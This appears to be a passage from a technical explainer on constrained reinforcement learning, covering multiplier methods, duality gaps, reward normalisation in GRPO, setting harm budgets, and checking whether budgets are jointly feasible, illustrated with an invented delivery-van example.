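The standard multiplier update also fails here because it oscillates around the solution without settling. Ramirez and colleagues recommend the augmented Lagrangian, which adds a penalty on the square of the violation. With a large enough coefficient, this term turns the hump into a bowl near the solution. They used an equivalent update and recovered the right answer at all eight limits they tried, from 0.1 to 0.8.

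An older theorem seems to contradict this example. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that weights and limits give the same set of best trade-offs in a CMDP. For any set of multipliers, the best value of the Lagrangian bounds what the constrained problem can achieve. The duality gap is the distance between the tightest such bound and the true optimum. The paper shows that this gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy stays strictly within every limit.

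The proof describes each policy by the share of discounted time it spends in each combination of state and action. For any two policies, some third policy has the average of their shares. Expected reward and expected costs are linear in the shares, so the third policy's reward and costs are also the averages of theirs. The best reward is therefore a concave function of the limits, meaning that its graph never lies below a straight line drawn between two of its points. This concavity and the spare room together make the gap zero.

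A CMDP allows random policies, whereas the cosine example requires a single x. Suppose the example allowed a random draw, with x = π/2 chosen 60% of the time and x = 0 otherwise. The expected cost would be 0.6, exactly at the limit, and the expected loss would be 0.4, half the loss of the best single x. A weight of 1 makes both x = 0 and x = π/2 optimal, so this mix would also be optimal. The duality gap in the original example, 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, is the extra loss from ruling out mixtures.

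Trained policies are between these cases, because a neural network can represent only some policies. Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap for such a network is at most a constant times e/(1 − γ), where e measures the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor. In their test, an agent had to avoid an unsafe bridge 99% of the time, and the gap grew as they made its policy coarser. They acknowledge that common networks may not approximate every policy, since many output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of a distribution over actions.

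A zero gap also doesn't guarantee that training with the right weights will find the right policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three places. An agent must spend at least a third of its time at each of two monitoring posts, and as much of the rest as possible at a base. From the base it must move to one of the posts. From a post it can stay or return to the base. If the agent chooses between its two moves with equal probability, it spends a third of its time in each place, which is optimal.

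In the weighted version, the agent receives a reward of 1 for each step at the base, λ_1 for each step at the first post and λ_2 for each step at the second. If both weights are below 1, the agent spends half its time at the base, leaving too little for the posts. If either is above 1, it stays forever at the post with the higher weight. If both equal 1, every place gives the same reward, so every policy is optimal and maximizing reward doesn't distinguish the intended policy from the others.

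The same difficulty arises in the van example. With a budget of 5 close calls of each kind, the best choice is an equal mix of Early-braking and Late-braking. If the two weights are equal and between 2.5 and 10, that mix is optimal, but so is either policy on its own.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose updating the multipliers while the system is in use instead of during training. They first train one policy that takes sampled values of the multipliers as an input. When the agent falls behind at one post, that post's multiplier rises and the agent goes there. The agent's behaviour over time meets the requirements and comes close to the best reward, although no single setting of the policy is optimal. In a larger test with four regions, all 100 runs met their requirements. However, the weights are no longer fixed, and an agent that falls behind on one requirement makes up for it later.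 For the van, that could mean more harm to pedestrians one week and less the next.

### How normalising the scores changes the weights

Some training methods rescale the scores, which can change what a weight means. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a popular method for training language models, generates a group of answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's scores. Training then makes answers with positive rescaled scores more likely.

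Suppose the designer first combines reward and costs into one score, S = R − Σ_k w_k C_k, and GRPO then normalises it. Write σ_S for the standard deviation of the combined score within the group and σ_k for that of cost k. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, show that the effective weight on the standardised cost k is

w_k σ_k / σ_S.

The effective weight depends on how much the answers differ. If they all have the same reward and differ only in cost k, then σ_S equals w_k σ_k and the effective weight is 1, whatever weight the designer chose.

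That may explain one of the paper's results. An agent crosses a grid in which a fifth of the tiles are lava, and it earns a reward only when it reaches its goal. With combined scores, a lava weight of just 0.01 was enough to bring visits to lava close to their minimum. In groups where every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails, even a tiny penalty on lava provides the whole signal.

Girgis and colleagues instead standardise the reward and each cost separately, then apply the weights. With this change, raising the lava weight gradually reduced visits to lava, and the agent reached its goal more often. They focus mainly on budgets, and also report gains over combined scores in driving and mathematics.

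Standardising each score separately changes the trade-off rates that a designer may have used to choose the weights. Combining the scores first divides everything in a group by the same number, so three rear-end close calls still count as much as one pedestrian close call within that group. With separate standardising, the penalty for one unit of harm k becomes w_k/σ_k. If two harms have equal weights, and one occurs in half of the answers and the other in a tenth, their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.3, so one event of the rarer harm counts about 1.7 times as much. Its penalty rises further as training makes it rarer. In effect, each weight becomes a swing weight in which the swing is one standard deviation. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't exactly preserve the original objective. This matters less with budgets, because the multipliers adjust until the policy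 meets the limits, whereas nothing corrects the shift when the weights are fixed.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) recommend separate normalisation for another reason. Suppose GRPO compares two answers, each of which can earn two rewards of 0 or 1. The normalised scores are −0.71 and 0.71 whether the totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, even though the better answer earns both rewards in the second case. Normalising each reward before adding them doubles the scores in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41. In a tool-use task, a small model trained this way followed the required format 80.7% of the time, compared with 76.3% under GRPO. A model trained with a seemingly simpler change, leaving out the division by the standard deviation, never produced the right format.

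Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026), in *BalCapRL*, extend the argument to rewards that can take any value, which they use to train models to write image captions. They object that combining rewards before normalising them makes all answers with the same weighted total look alike. This matters less if the designer means the weights as exchange rates, since outcomes with equal totals are then supposed to be equally good. Normalising each reward separately improved their captions, which is evidence about how well the models learn but doesn't show that the training respects a stated rate.

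### When one objective is much easier than another

Liu and colleagues also found that a model may pursue an easy objective almost regardless of that objective's weight. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and another for keeping the response within 4,000 tokens (short pieces of text). Staying within the limit is the easier objective. A model with 1.5 billion parameters earned nearly the maximum reward for length within about 100 training steps, while its correctness fell at first.

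They then tried to weaken the effect of the length limit on a 7-billion-parameter model. They left the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and 0.5. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the share of responses over the limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. It rose clearly only when they lowered the weight to 0.25.

Their remedy is to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one. A response earns the length reward only if its answer is also correct, so the model gains nothing from a short wrong answer. The table gives results on AIME with both weights set to 1. GDPO is the version that normalises each reward separately.

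| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Correct answers | Responses over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, length reward only if correct | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, length reward only if correct | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward, lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 also had a steadier effect on length.

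Liu and colleagues conclude that weights are unreliable when objectives differ greatly in difficulty, but their figures suggest a simpler explanation for part of the result. GDPO with the conditional reward scores 4.6 points higher on correctness than with the ordinary reward, but 12.1 points more of its responses exceed the length limit. Under a plain weighted sum, the shorter, less accurate model is better whenever the length weight is above 4.6/12.1, or about 0.38. Of the weights tested, 1, 0.75 and 0.5 are above that threshold and only 0.25 is below it, so the model may have been roughly following the weights. This check is rough because AIME was a test and not the training data, and because GDPO applies its weights to normalised rewards. It also doesn't explain the early fall in correctness. Still, it suggests calculating the weight at which the better model should change before concluding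 that the weight has no effect on training. In the van example, lowering w_P from 3 to 2 while w_R stays at 1 doesn't change the best policy, which remains Early-braking until w_P falls below 1.75.

Conditional rewards suit objectives with a clear order of priority, but work less well for harms that all matter. If the van earned a bonus for avoiding rear-end close calls only on trips without a pedestrian one, it would have no further incentive to protect the driver behind once it had endangered a pedestrian. Ye and colleagues instead use a condition as a limit inside a weighted sum. A caption earns its reward for good language only if its length is within a set range of the reference caption's length. They prefer this to a steady penalty on length, which could push the model towards the reference length before it had explored alternatives.

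### When weights are the better choice

Despite these problems, weights suit harms that have no natural limit. If the van's neighbours want less engine noise, for example, the designer only has to estimate how much quiet is worth. Even Ramirez and colleagues grant that a penalty works with ordinary training software and that moderate tuning is often good enough.

A weighted problem also returns a policy no matter how strict the designer is. No policy or mix of policies keeps both of the van's harms at 2 close calls per 1,000 km, so those budgets can't be met. Setting both weights to 12 instead gives the policy Slow, which has 3 of each. This is useful if the van must operate regardless, but the designer can only tell from the measurements if 3 is too dangerous.

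Weights also keep rewarding reductions after a harm has fallen to an acceptable level. When Girgis and colleagues gave their grid agent budgets of 1% for stepping on lava and for running low on battery, the version with separate standardising let both rates rise towards the limits, because using the budgets helped it reach the goal. Subtracting a small fixed penalty from the task reward for each lava tile the agent steps on would give it a reason to stay further below the limit when it can do so with little loss of task reward.

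## Setting a budget for each harm

For some harms a designer can say how much is acceptable, perhaps because a law sets a maximum or because human drivers already cause a known amount. The designer can then enter that amount as a budget and leave the weights to the training procedure. The work takes five steps:

1. Choose a unit that people can picture, such as close calls per 1,000 km or the share of time spent speeding.
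2. Measure a baseline, such as the harm the system does when it trains for the task reward alone.
3. Set a limit on each harm.
4. Train with one multiplier for each budget.
5. Read off the shadow prices, and reconsider any limit whose price looks too high or too low.

### Turning a limit into a rate

Few people could say whether 0.1 is a strict limit on a discounted sum of costs. Roy and colleagues avoid the question by using indicator costs, which are 1 when a named behaviour happens and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted cost of behaviour k is then

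J_k(π) = Z × Pr(behaviour k is happening), where Z = Σ_t γ^t.

The sum runs over the steps of an episode (one complete run of the task), and the probability gives step t a weight proportional to γ^t. Dividing both sides of J_k(π) ≤ d_k by Z gives a normalised threshold, d_k/Z, which is a rate between 0 and 1, so the percentages in their earlier example could be used directly as limits.

Two of their settings show why the division matters. In a small arena, they used a discount factor of 0.9, so Z is about 10 in a long episode, and their limit of 1% of the time on lava equals a discounted budget of 0.1. In a much larger open world, they used a discount factor of 0.99, so Z is about 100, and their limit of 0.1% of the time on lava equals the same discounted budget, although it is a tenth of the first limit.

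Discounting also gives most of the weight to the start of an episode. With a factor of 0.9, the first ten steps carry about 65% of it, so an agent could stand in lava later on and add little to the discounted total. In practice, Roy and colleagues therefore compare the limit with a plain average over recent steps. Their other limits allowed an agent to be off the ground at most 40% of the time and above a speed limit at most 1% of the time. To require the opposite of a behaviour, a designer swaps the 1 and the 0 in the cost. Changing the sign of the cost instead would turn a penalty into a bonus, which an agent may drag out an episode to collect.

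An indicator that stays at 1 for as long as a behaviour lasts measures the share of time spent on it, which suits lava or speeding. For close calls, the designer probably wants to count events, so the cost should be 1 only at the step where each one begins. The resulting rates can be tiny. If the invented van averages 20 km/h and makes one decision a second, a limit of 4 close calls per 1,000 km allows one every 45,000 steps. Roy and colleagues updated each multiplier from the latest 2,000 steps, which should contain about 20 lava steps at a 1% limit. At the van's limit, only about one batch of that size in 22 would contain a close call, so training would need far larger batches or a more common event as a stand-in.

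Indicators also don't measure severity. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, uses an indicator for breaking a speed limit, so an agent slightly over the limit incurs the same cost as one far over it. Its cost for rising too high, by contrast, grows with the excess height. A graded cost distinguishes small violations from large ones, but its average is no longer a rate that people can picture. Using several indicators at increasing levels of severity, like the nested injury levels described earlier, keeps both advantages but requires more budgets.

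### Where the limit comes from

An outside requirement is the easiest source to defend, but it often defines the harm without setting a budget for it. For example, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026), in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train systems to advise simulated diabetes patients, and take the clinical limits for blood glucose as 70 and 180 mg/dL. Those limits define the harmful event, but a budget on an indicator cost also has to specify how much time outside the range is acceptable.

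Sometimes nobody can tell the system the limit in advance. Zuo and He (2025), in *Ensuring Safety in an Uncertain Environment*, give the examples of a vehicle on unfamiliar roads or under foreign traffic law, and of a new drug whose safe dose is unknown. Their method estimates the limits from noisy readings the agent receives as it acts. A pessimistic version trains against the strictest limit that fits the readings so far, and an optimistic version against the loosest. They prove that the total violation over T episodes grows roughly with √T, so the average per episode shrinks. Someone still has to decide what the limit should be, because the method only helps an agent discover one that already exists.

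A human baseline, like the one Werling and colleagues use, is easy to explain and is usually available for harms that people already cause and record. A new kind of harm may have no human baseline.

A third source for a budget is the system's own behavior without constraints. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) first trained simulated robots without constraints, then set limits at 25%, 50% and 75% of the cost those robots incurred. Its method met all three limits in every environment tested. Roy and colleagues object that this approach needs a separate phase of training just to learn the scale of the costs, which is unnecessary when the limit is a rate. They seem right about the scale, but a baseline still shows how far a limit is from what the system would otherwise do. The larger problem is that a limit set as a percentage of unconstrained harm allows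 a more reckless system to do more harm.

The fourth source is the range that the system could achieve. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, train a policy to choose the safer of two candidate answers to each prompt, subject to a minimum average helpfulness. They set the minimum at

reference score + 0.7 × (highest achievable score − reference score),

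so the policy has to close 70% of the gap. The reference policy scored −0.887 for helpfulness and the minimum came out at −0.647, which implies that the highest achievable score was about −0.545. The trained policy scored −0.648 on the training data, a hair below the minimum, and −0.629 on test data. Its safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60 on the training data.

A fractional minimum suits scores learned from people's comparisons. Latham and Moharrami point out that comparisons determine only the differences between answers' scores, so adding a constant to every score changes no comparison but does change whether the policy meets a fixed minimum. A fractional minimum moves by the same constant. The choice of 70% is still arbitrary, and they warn that their threshold is "not an externally calibrated welfare floor".

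The table applies each source to the van, whose unconstrained policy is Fast. P and R are again pedestrian and rear-end close calls per 1,000 km.

| Source of the limits (invented) | P at most | R at most | Best the van can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| City rule that covers only pedestrians | 3 | No limit | 91.25 deliveries, with R at 7.5 |
| Human drivers' rate of 5 for each harm, less a fifth | 4 | 4 | 70 deliveries |
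| Half the harm of the unconstrained van | 5 | 2 | No policy or mix meets both |
| 70% of the way from the unconstrained van to the lowest figure | 4.4 | 2.6 | No policy or mix meets both |

The city rule moves much of the danger to the drivers behind, whose close calls nearly double from 4 under Fast. The last two rows fail because each harm is lowest under a different policy, so limits that look reasonable one at a time can be impossible to meet together.

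### One limit for every task

To avoid all this, a designer might use the same number everywhere. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026) tested that in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, using Safety Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks in which most violations cost 1 per step and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps. They normally set each task's limit according to its difficulty, but in this test they set it at 20 for all six tasks, or roughly 2% of the steps in a full episode.

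The table shows the results for an ordinary multiplier method that had access to the true costs. The sixth task, Goal, already had a limit of 20.

| Task | Usual limit | Return at usual limit | Cost at usual limit | Return at limit of 20 | Cost at limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 2,619 | 4.8 | 2,803 | 20.8 |
| Walker2d | 5 | 3,057 | 4.9 | 3,075 | 19.5 |
| Humanoid | 5 | 5,876 | 5.0 | 6,248 | 19.7 |
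| Push | 35 | 4.77 | 36.2 | 1.81 | 19.8 |
| Button | 40 | 8.96 | 38.3 | 2.62 | 18.5 |

Returns fell by 62% on Push and 71% on Button, where the robot has to reach targets among obstacles. The other three methods tested did no better than 1.90 on Push and 1.97 on Button. Li and colleagues conclude that a uniform limit makes it impossible to tell good methods from bad ones on hard tasks, and that limits should rise with difficulty.

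That is a good reason for a benchmark, whose purpose is to compare algorithms, but a poor one for a robot that works near people, since a collision hurts just as much when the task is hard. If 20 is the most that people would accept, the sensible conclusion from the test is that robots trained by these methods aren't yet good enough at Push and Button to be worth using.

### One multiplier for each budget

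Once the limits are set, each budget gets its own multiplier and usually its own critic, a network that predicts future totals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes one critic for the reward and another for the cost. Roy and colleagues use a separate critic for every cost, so changing a multiplier doesn't change what any critic has to predict. They also rescale the multipliers and the weight on the task reward to add up to 1. Otherwise, a limit that the agent takes a long time to learn to meet can push its multiplier so high that training becomes unstable. The designer can recover each shadow price by dividing the rescaled multiplier by the weight on the task reward.

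Some methods may need retuning when a limit changes. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) tuned several methods on a simulated humanoid with a cost limit of 20, then changed the limit to 10 and to 50. The paper's proposed method adapted well to the new limits.

Now suppose the van's designer adopts the human baseline with its margin, so that both budgets are 4. The best policy can be worked out by hand. The budgets allow 8 close calls in total. Early-braking and Late-braking each have 10, and Slow has 6, so a mix with Slow on half the trips has 8. Splitting the other half equally between Early-braking and Late-braking brings each harm to exactly 4:

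- P = 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 8 + 0.5 × 3 = 4
- R = 0.25 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 4
- Deliveries = 0.25 × 90 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70

The multipliers show that no other mix does better. With both set to 10, Early-braking, Late-braking and Slow each score −10 and Fast scores −40, so every mix satisfies deliveries − 10P − 10R ≤ −10. If P and R are at most 4, deliveries can be at most −10 + 40 + 40 = 70.

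Each harm has a shadow price of 10 deliveries. If the designer raises the pedestrian budget from 4 to 5, the van can make 80 deliveries a day, and if both budgets rise to 5, it can make 90. Setting the budgets below the human rate therefore means 20 fewer deliveries a day. Once both budgets exceed 5, the shadow price drops to 2.5 deliveries, because the van has stopped using Slow and can make more deliveries only by adding some Fast trips.

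Equal penalty weights also imply that the designer considers the two kinds of close call equally bad. A designer who thinks pedestrian close calls are worse should try budgets of 3 for pedestrian close calls and 5 for rear-end ones, which still allow 70 deliveries.

Fixed weights cannot reproduce this solution reliably, even if the designer comes very close to the right values.

| Weight on each harm | Fast | Early-braking | Late-braking | Slow | What the van learns |
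|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | −26 | 0 | 0 | −4 | Early-braking or Late-braking: 90 deliveries, one harm at 8 |
| 10 | −40 | −10 | −10 | −10 | Any of the three, or any mix of them |
| 11 | −54 | −20 | −20 | −16 | Slow: 50 deliveries, both harms at 3 |

At 9, either policy breaks one of the budgets. At 11, the van meets both but makes 20 fewer deliveries than the budgets allow. At exactly 10, the correct mix is one of infinitely many equally good answers.

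The multiplier update avoids this problem because it keeps changing the multipliers during training. Both start at zero, so the van first learns Fast, which has 6 pedestrian close calls too many and exactly the 4 rear-end ones permitted. Only the pedestrian multiplier therefore rises at first. With small steps, both multipliers eventually hover around 10 while the van switches among the other three policies. Each multiplier changes in proportion to the excess harm, so if it stays near 10, the excess must average about zero. The only shares of the three policies that achieve this for both harms are 25%, 25% and 50%. The designer should therefore deploy the policies in those shares rather than use only the last one from training, which could be far over a budget.

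### What an expected-cost budget leaves out

A budget gives no credit for reducing harm below the limit, because the multiplier falls to zero when there is slack. The penalty returns only after the average exceeds the limit, as *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, and that may be late if the cost estimates lag behind the policy. When the limit rose from 5 to 20 in the three running tasks of the uniform-limit test, the robots' costs rose about fourfold, for 0.6% to 7% more reward. Many people would think the extra reward too small to justify the added harm, but the constrained problem doesn't penalize harm within the limit.

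A budget also limits only the average harm, so a policy can meet it by offsetting rare catastrophes with many safe runs, as *SteinGate* (2026) warns. In the van's mix, pedestrians face a rate of 8 on a quarter of trips, and drivers behind the van face the same rate on another quarter.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates the problem with 100 episodes and a harm budget of 25. If 90 episodes cause no harm and 10 cause 100 units each, the average is 10, well within budget, but the worst tenth average four times the budget. Long tails like this are common in robotics because, as Li and colleagues note, a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble.

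Tetteh and Fleming then measured the worst tenth of episodes for five standard methods on three navigation tasks, and found that it averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of the policies broke the ordinary budget too, so those figures partly reflect failed training. One method did keep its average to 19 on the simplest task, but its worst tenth averaged 139. Stricter constraints didn't help, because on the tasks with many hazards the robots almost stopped making progress before the worst episodes came within the limit.

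Results were much better on tasks where a robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit, with several methods keeping even the worst tenth within budget while still earning high rewards. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that this is possible when episodes are often both safe and successful. On one running task, every episode of their own method's policy was safe, compared with 7% on one of the navigation tasks. They caution that every success came from a running task and every failure from a navigation task, so something else about the tasks could explain the difference. They also tested only one cost at a time, so it is unclear how hard it would be to control the worst cases of several harms at once.

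An indicator cost can address part of this problem. The designer can define a cost that is 1 if an episode's total harm exceeds 25 and 0 otherwise, and let it equal 1 in at most, say, 5% of episodes. The policy with ten very bad episodes in a hundred would then break this limit. But once an episode's harm passes 25, further harm in that episode doesn't count against the limit, so it is best used alongside a budget on average harm.

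Finally, a budget applies to the conditions in which the designer measures the cost. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual methods generally don't guarantee that the limits hold while the system is learning, which matters if it learns on real streets. A system that meets a limit by the end of training may also exceed it in use. Kwon and colleagues tested eight algorithms on simulated patients, covering three types of diabetes and three age groups. Policies that satisfied their constraints on the training patients often broke safety requirements on new patients, whose bodies responded differently to insulin.

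Their remedy was a separate program that predicts each patient's glucose and steers the policy away from advice that looks dangerous. It increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13% to 14% for two of the stronger algorithms. The program sets its lower limit at 80 mg/dL, above the clinical limit of 70, to allow for errors in its predictions.

Latham and Moharrami use a similar margin against errors in their learned scores. A cautious version of their algorithm raises the minimum helpfulness by the largest error they expect, and returns no policy if it can't find one that meets the raised minimum. With high probability, any policy it returns meets the original minimum on average over a fixed set of prompts. The guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts or a different mix of prompts.

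If the van moves to a busier district, a policy trained in the old district may exceed the budgets until the designer retrains it.

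## Checking that all the budgets can be met together

Two of the four sets of limits tried on the invented delivery van were impossible to meet together, even though the van could meet each limit on its own. An ordinary training run gives no error message when this happens. The multipliers rise, but training continues and still produces a policy. Designers therefore benefit from checking the budgets before training and knowing how to recognize an impossible set during it.

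Suppose the designer allows 2.5 close calls of each kind per 1,000 km. Early-braking meets the pedestrian budget (P) with 2 close calls, and Late-braking meets the rear-end budget (R) with 2. The table shows two weighted totals alongside the van's figures.

| Policy (invented) | P | R | P + R | P + 5R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| Early-braking | 2 | 8 | 10 | 42 |
| Late-braking | 8 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
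| Slow | 3 | 3 | 6 | 18 |

P + R is at least 6 under every policy. It is also at least 6 under every mix, because its value under a mix is an average of its values under the policies in that mix. The two budgets add up to 5, so no policy or mix can meet both.

You can't always tell whether the budgets can be met together by adding up the harms. The limits of 4.4 and 2.6 from the earlier table add up to 7, which looks safe, but they can't both be met either. We can see this by counting each rear-end close call five times. P + 5R is never below 18, but meeting both budgets would require it to be at most 4.4 + 5 × 2.6 = 17.4.

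### Why some set of weights always exposes a clash

The achievable set contains every combination of expected costs that some policy or mix of policies can produce. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker (2012) explain in *Pareto Curves for Probabilistic Model Checking* that this set is a convex polytope when the decision problem has finitely many states and actions. A polytope is a shape with flat sides, and "convex" means that the straight line between any two points of the set stays inside it. The van's achievable set is a four-sided figure with one policy at each corner.

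Write w·J for the weighted total Σ_k w_k J_k, and w·d for the same total of the budgets. The budgets d are impossible to meet together exactly when there are weights w, none negative and not all zero, such that

min_π w·J(π) > w·d.

One half of this claim is easy to prove. If a policy met every budget, its weighted harm could not exceed the weighted budgets, whatever the weights. So if any set of weights satisfies the inequality, the budgets cannot all be met together.

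The other half, that such weights exist for every clash, depends on convexity. The pairs of budgets that the van can meet are the points of the achievable set together with every point that is looser on one or both harms, and they also form a convex set. If d lies outside a closed convex set, a straight line (or a plane, with more harms) separates d from the set, and the direction of that line gives the weights. No weight can be negative, because the set extends without limit towards looser budgets and would otherwise cross the line. Forejt and his co-authors state the theorem for quantities to be maximised, so the signs are reversed for harms.

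For the van, four inequalities describe every pair of budgets that it can meet:

- d_P ≥ 2
- d_R ≥ 2
- 5d_P + d_R ≥ 18
- d_P + 5d_R ≥ 18

The test assumes that the van may mix policies. Budgets of 2.5 for pedestrians and 5.5 for following drivers satisfy all four inequalities, and the van can meet both budgets by using Early-braking on half its trips and Slow on the rest. If it had to use the same policy on every trip, it couldn't meet both, and no choice of weights would reveal the problem. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) also relies on random policies for convexity and leaves deterministic ones to future work.

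### Computing the answer

With a small, fully known model, a linear program settles the question. Let x(s,a) be the expected number of times that the system takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted by γ per step. Let ρ(s) be the probability of starting in state s, and T(s | s′,a′) the probability of moving to s after taking action a′ in state s′. The program is to minimise a number t subject to

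x(s,a) ≥ 0 for every state and action,

Σ_a x(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} T(s | s′,a′) x(s′,a′) for every state s,

Σ_{s,a} x(s,a) C_k(s,a) ≤ d_k + t for every harm k.

The middle line ensures that the system acts in a state only as often as it starts or arrives there. The last line loosens every budget by the same amount t. If the smallest possible t is zero or less, the budgets can all be met, and x gives a policy that meets them by taking action a in state s with probability x(s,a) / Σ_a′ x(s,a′). If t is positive, the budgets can't all be met, and t is the smallest equal loosening that would make this possible. For the van, t is 0.5 when both budgets are 2.5, and 0.1 when they are 4.4 and 2.6. When both are 4, t is −1, so each budget could be lowered by 1 and still be met. If the harms have different units, the designer should first divide each by some meaningful amount, since otherwise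 an equal loosening makes little sense.

This kind of test comes from model checking, in which a program checks whether a model of a system has some stated property. Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, asked whether one controller can satisfy several properties at once, each with at least a required probability. For example, a server may have to answer every request from two clients, and serving one more reliably may mean serving the other less reliably.

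Etessami and colleagues proved that if the properties are about reaching certain final states, three conditions are equivalent: the linear program has a solution, some policy that looks only at the current state meets the requirements, and some policy of any kind meets them. So if the program has no solution, no policy meets the requirements, even one that remembers everything that has happened. The computing time grows polynomially with the size of the model. They credit Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger with a similar result for discounted totals, the kind in the program above.

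Linear programs become slow on large models, so Forejt and colleagues search for the separating weights directly. Adapted to harms, their method is:

1. Choose some weights and find the policy with the lowest weighted harm.
2. If that harm exceeds the weighted budgets, stop, because the budgets clash.
3. Otherwise, add the policy to a list. If some mix of the policies on the list meets every budget, stop, because the budgets are jointly feasible.
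4. Otherwise, choose weights that separate the budgets from every mix on the list, and return to step 1.

They suggest first putting all the weight on one harm at a time, then choosing the weights that separate by the widest margin. Here is the method applied to the van's limits of 4.4 and 2.6.

| Round (invented example) | Weights on P and R | Policy with the lowest weighted harm | Its weighted harm | Weighted budgets |
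|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 0 | Early-braking | 2 | 4.4 |
| 2 | 0 and 1 | Late-braking | 2 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 1/2 and 1/2 | Slow | 3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1/6 and 5/6 | Slow or Late-braking | 3 | 2.9 |

In the fourth round the lowest weighted harm exceeds the weighted budgets, so the search ends. The number of rounds can grow exponentially with the model's size, but it was usually small on the practical examples that Forejt and colleagues tried. Their method was up to 150 times faster than linear programming and handled models more than ten times larger.

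A negative answer may need to convince someone who doesn't trust the software, and verification tools have had bugs of their own. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, therefore have the program supply a proof that is easy to check. The proof consists of the weights w and one number v(s) for each state. For discounted harms, the equivalent check is that

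v(s) ≤ Σ_k w_k C_k(s,a) + γ Σ_{s′} T(s′ | s,a) v(s′) for every state and action,

and that the average of v over the starting states is greater than w·d. The inequality ensures that no policy starting from s can have a weighted harm below v(s). A regulator could confirm it with one line of arithmetic per state and action, without rerunning the search.

None of this applies fully to a neural network that drives from camera images. The linear program needs a finite list of states and the probability of every transition, which a designer doesn't have for real streets. The search over weights needs only a way to minimise a weighted sum. Ordinary reinforcement learning provides one, but training may stop short of the true minimum.

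If a trained policy, or a mix of several, keeps every measured harm within its budget, the budgets can be met together, apart from measurement error. If training can't bring the weighted harm below the weighted budgets, the budgets probably conflict, but a larger network or a longer run might still succeed.

Hao, Liu and Xu (2026), in *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, face a similar difficulty with a stricter requirement, that a system should never enter an unsafe state. They train a network to estimate whether the system can stay safe from its current state. They tested it on an emergency-braking problem with a known boundary between states where the system can stay safe and states where it can't, and the network's boundary followed the true one over most of the range. This is encouraging, but the network's estimate doesn't prove that the system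 can stay safe.

### Slater's condition

Many results about budgets require Slater's condition, which is slightly stronger than joint feasibility. It holds if some policy keeps every cost strictly below its budget. The earlier results on shadow prices and the zero duality gap assumed this spare room.

The spare room matters because it limits how large the multipliers can get. Suppose a policy π̂ stays at least m below every budget. At the optimal multipliers, the best value of the Lagrangian is V*, the highest reward within the budgets, so π̂ can't do better than that:

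V* ≥ J_R(π̂) + Σ_k λ_k* (d_k − J_k(π̂)) ≥ J_R(π̂) + m Σ_k λ_k*.

Rearranging gives

Σ_k λ_k* ≤ (V* − J_R(π̂)) / m.

With both of the van's budgets at 4, Slow has a margin of 1 and makes 50 deliveries, while the best mix makes 70. The multipliers can therefore add up to at most 20. They are 10 each, so they reach this limit.

With both budgets at 3, only Slow complies, and it has no margin, so the budgets are feasible but Slater's condition fails. Multipliers of 10 and 10 are optimal, but so are 100 and 100, so the multipliers no longer determine a single trade-off between deliveries and harm. A slight overestimate of either harm would make the budgets look impossible to meet. If the designer can accept budgets of 3.2, Slater's condition holds again and the van can make 54 deliveries.

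Recent theory still assumes that some policy meets every budget with room to spare. Li, Shu and colleagues give algorithms that, with high probability, break no budget at any point during learning, but these algorithms need to be given such a policy and the amount of each budget it uses. They suggest that a cautious rule-based controller could serve as this policy in a self-driving car. They also offer a version that finds the policy itself, but it may exceed the budgets by a bounded amount, and it still requires that such a policy exists.

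Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger assumption because their system doesn't know exactly how its surroundings will respond. They assume that some policy stays below the budget by a fixed margin under every response consistent with prior knowledge. When the limits themselves are unknown, Zuo and He require that some policy strictly satisfy whichever estimated limits the agent trains against. If the van's designer knew only that each limit was between 2.5 and 4, no policy could meet both limits at 2.5, even though the true limits might be achievable.

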